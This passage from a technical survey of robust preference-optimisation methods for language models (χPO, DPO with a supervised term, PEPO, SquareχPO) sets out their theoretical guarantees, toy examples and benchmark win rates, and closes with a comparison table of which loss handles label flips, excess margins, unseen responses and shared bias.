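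A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's answers may be inaccurate on a new policy's, and the chi-squared divergence also bounds how much larger the error can become. Penalizing this divergence therefore lowers a policy's score in line with the uncertainty about that score, which Huang and colleagues call pessimism. They prove that, with a suitable β, the lost reward shrinks as √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of the target policy and n is the number of comparisons. The proof requires a policy class that contains the ideal solution, bounded implicit rewards and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which can be cyclic, they prove that no method can achieve single-policy concentrability.

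They illustrate the mechanism with four answers. The reference policy gives a₀ a probability of one half, a₁ and a₂ only 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the others, but the learner also considers a model in which a₂ rather than a₁ has the reward of 1. With n = 10 comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears. The learner then cannot tell the two reward models apart from the data and may pick the wrong one. The resulting policies are as follows.

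| Policy | Probability of a₀ | Probability of a₂ | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.55 (about the best value) | 62% | 15% | 0.34 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

Tuning β brings DPO close to χPO at this small n, but the gap widens with more data. χPO protects the learner against a wrong guess about which reward model is correct. If the learner chose between the two reward models with equal probability, both methods would earn about 0.5 on average at β = 0.1, because DPO gains as much from a right guess as it loses from a wrong one.

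χPO does not remove the freedom in the three-answer example. With the same target margin of log 9, the policies (0.71, 0.29, 0) and (0.088, 0.012, 0.9) still have equal losses. The guarantee works because an answer as common as C under the reference policy would normally appear in a larger dataset, while the penalty keeps rare answers from gaining too much.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as judge.

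| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates a low β and long training far better than DPO. Its best win rate, however, is only 0.7 points above DPO's, well within the variation between seeds, and at β = 0.05 it too declines by the fourth pass. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β, so the table does not compare the methods at equal KL divergence. The results support χPO as protection against poor settings more than as a way to reach higher quality.

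### Adding a supervised term

Liu and colleagues add an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, with weight λ:

ℓ(z) − λ log π(y⁺|x).

The extra supervised term depends on the chosen answer's own probability, so training can no longer freely move probability to other answers. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO drives the second answer's probability to zero but does not determine how the other two share the rest. An even split gives an average reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. Adding the supervised term moves all the probability to the first answer.

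The term also works with smoothing. In the earlier example with A, B and C, adding it to cDPO with λ = 0.1 gives a single optimum at about (0.91, 0.09, 0), where the margin is finite and C has zero probability. But if the label is reversed, the optimum is (0.09, 0.91, 0), because the term raises the probability of whichever answer the dataset records as chosen. It also reduces C's probability to zero when C is the best of the three answers.

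Liu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a contest between a policy and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well but gives the policy a low score, and the policy must do well against that choice. They prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the target policy. To turn the contest into a simple loss, they swap the order in which the policy and the adversary choose, which requires a convex set of reward models. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when the set is not convex, as with neural networks. Their counterexample has only two possible reward models, and the supervised term rates the two corresponding policies equally, so it cannot avoid the bad one.

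Liu and colleagues followed the training recipes of two released chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. They report that the probability of chosen answers fell less with the combined loss, which also beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. However, Nguyen and colleagues showed in experiments that a fine-tuning loss does not always stop the decline in win rate.

### Agreement between separately trained policies

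χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the answers, and the guarantee for the supervised term requires a known policy that the data cover well. Many datasets violate these assumptions. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4.

Barla and colleagues avoid this requirement with PEPO, introduced in February 2026. It divides the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate policy on each, using small adapters on the same base model. The training loss also uses slightly smaller target margins where a policy is uncertain. The final probability of an answer is proportional to the lowest probability any policy assigns it, after rescaling for each prompt.

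If one policy is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the other is (0.09, 0.01, 0.9), the combination is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Answer C drops out because the policies disagree about it. If both had learned to favour C, it would stay. An ensemble therefore protects against accidental guesses about unseen answers but does little against a bias that is found in every part of the data or that all the policies inherit from the base model.

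Barla and colleagues prove single-policy concentrability for the tabular setting, in which every prompt and answer has its own entry. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, so it is meaningless for text at any realistic dataset size. Extending the result to general model classes is an open problem.

In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. Llama 3.1 8B needed three policies, and the 7-billion-parameter models needed two. Larger ensembles did worse on Zephyr and Mistral because each policy had less data. The table gives each method's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2 at its best epoch.

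| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead at the best epoch suggests that it does more than prevent a late decline. Some of the gain may come simply from combining several models. PEPO also has practical drawbacks, because it needs all its policies to generate each answer and does not produce a single model that a developer could train further.

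### Combining coverage with label correction

SquareχPO, from Zhou and colleagues, brings the two kinds of protection together. It pairs χPO's implicit reward, which limits the gain of rare answers, with the flip-corrected squared error discussed with rDPO. For random flips at a known rate e, the bound on lost reward is proportional to

√(C/n) / (1 − 2e),

so poor coverage and flipped labels both raise the amount of data needed, but neither prevents the error from shrinking to zero.

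Zhou and colleagues also analyse a harsher error, Huber corruption, in which a share α of labels comes from an arbitrary and unknown distribution. This corruption can include a shared preference for longer responses, if that preference affects only some of the labels. Huber corruption adds a term proportional to √α to the bound, and this term does not shrink as n grows. The researchers expect that a sharper analysis could reduce the dependence on α, but more data from the same biased annotators cannot reveal the bias.

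The extra term grows to √(α/(1 − 2e)) if the corruption comes after the random flips rather than before, because the correction for flips also magnifies the effect of the corrupted labels. rDPO strengthens the preference for longer responses in the same way.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large and 1,697 synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial choices. About 38% of labels flipped at random, and a separate corruption step affected 10%. When the corruption came before the random flips, SquareχPO won 67.0% of comparisons against the model from before preference training, while χPO won 64.2%. When the corruption came after the flips, the win rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. The test set had only about 170 prompts, so even the larger difference could be due to chance. The experiment also had no DPO or rDPO baseline and no curve of quality against KL divergence, so it does not show whether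 the two protections work better together than separately.

### Which loss addresses which fault

The table sets the loss families against four faults. "Excess margin" means that a single label can push its pair's margin up without limit.

| Loss family | Random flips | Excess margin | Unseen responses | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Little protection | Finite target | No control | Weakens it slightly, along with true preferences |
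| rDPO | Corrects them if the rate is right and comparisons overlap | Makes it worse | No control | Strengthens it |
| Hinge, squared | Hinge keeps the majority's ranking if labels are plentiful; squared shrinks all margins | Finite target | Less drift at a given β for squared | Treats it as signal |
| KLDPO | Gives flipped labels more weight | No finite target | No control | May give more weight to labels that contradict it |
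| TPO, DPO-PRO | No correction | Finite target, for DPO-PRO only with soft labels | No control | Weakens it, along with true preferences |
| Dr. DPO, ROPO, PLC-DPO | Discount or reverse suspect labels | Usually no finite target | No control | May discard the labels that contradict it |
| χPO | No correction | Clipped at a set bound | Limits gains by rare answers | Treats it as signal |
| DPO with supervised term | Imitates the wrong answer | No finite target | Pulls probability back to chosen answers | Imitates it |
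| PEPO | No correction | Somewhat smaller margins | Removes answers on which the policies disagree | Keeps it if the policies share it |
| SquareχPO | Corrects them if the rate is known | Clipped at a set bound | Limits gains by rare answers | Leaves an error that more data does not remove |
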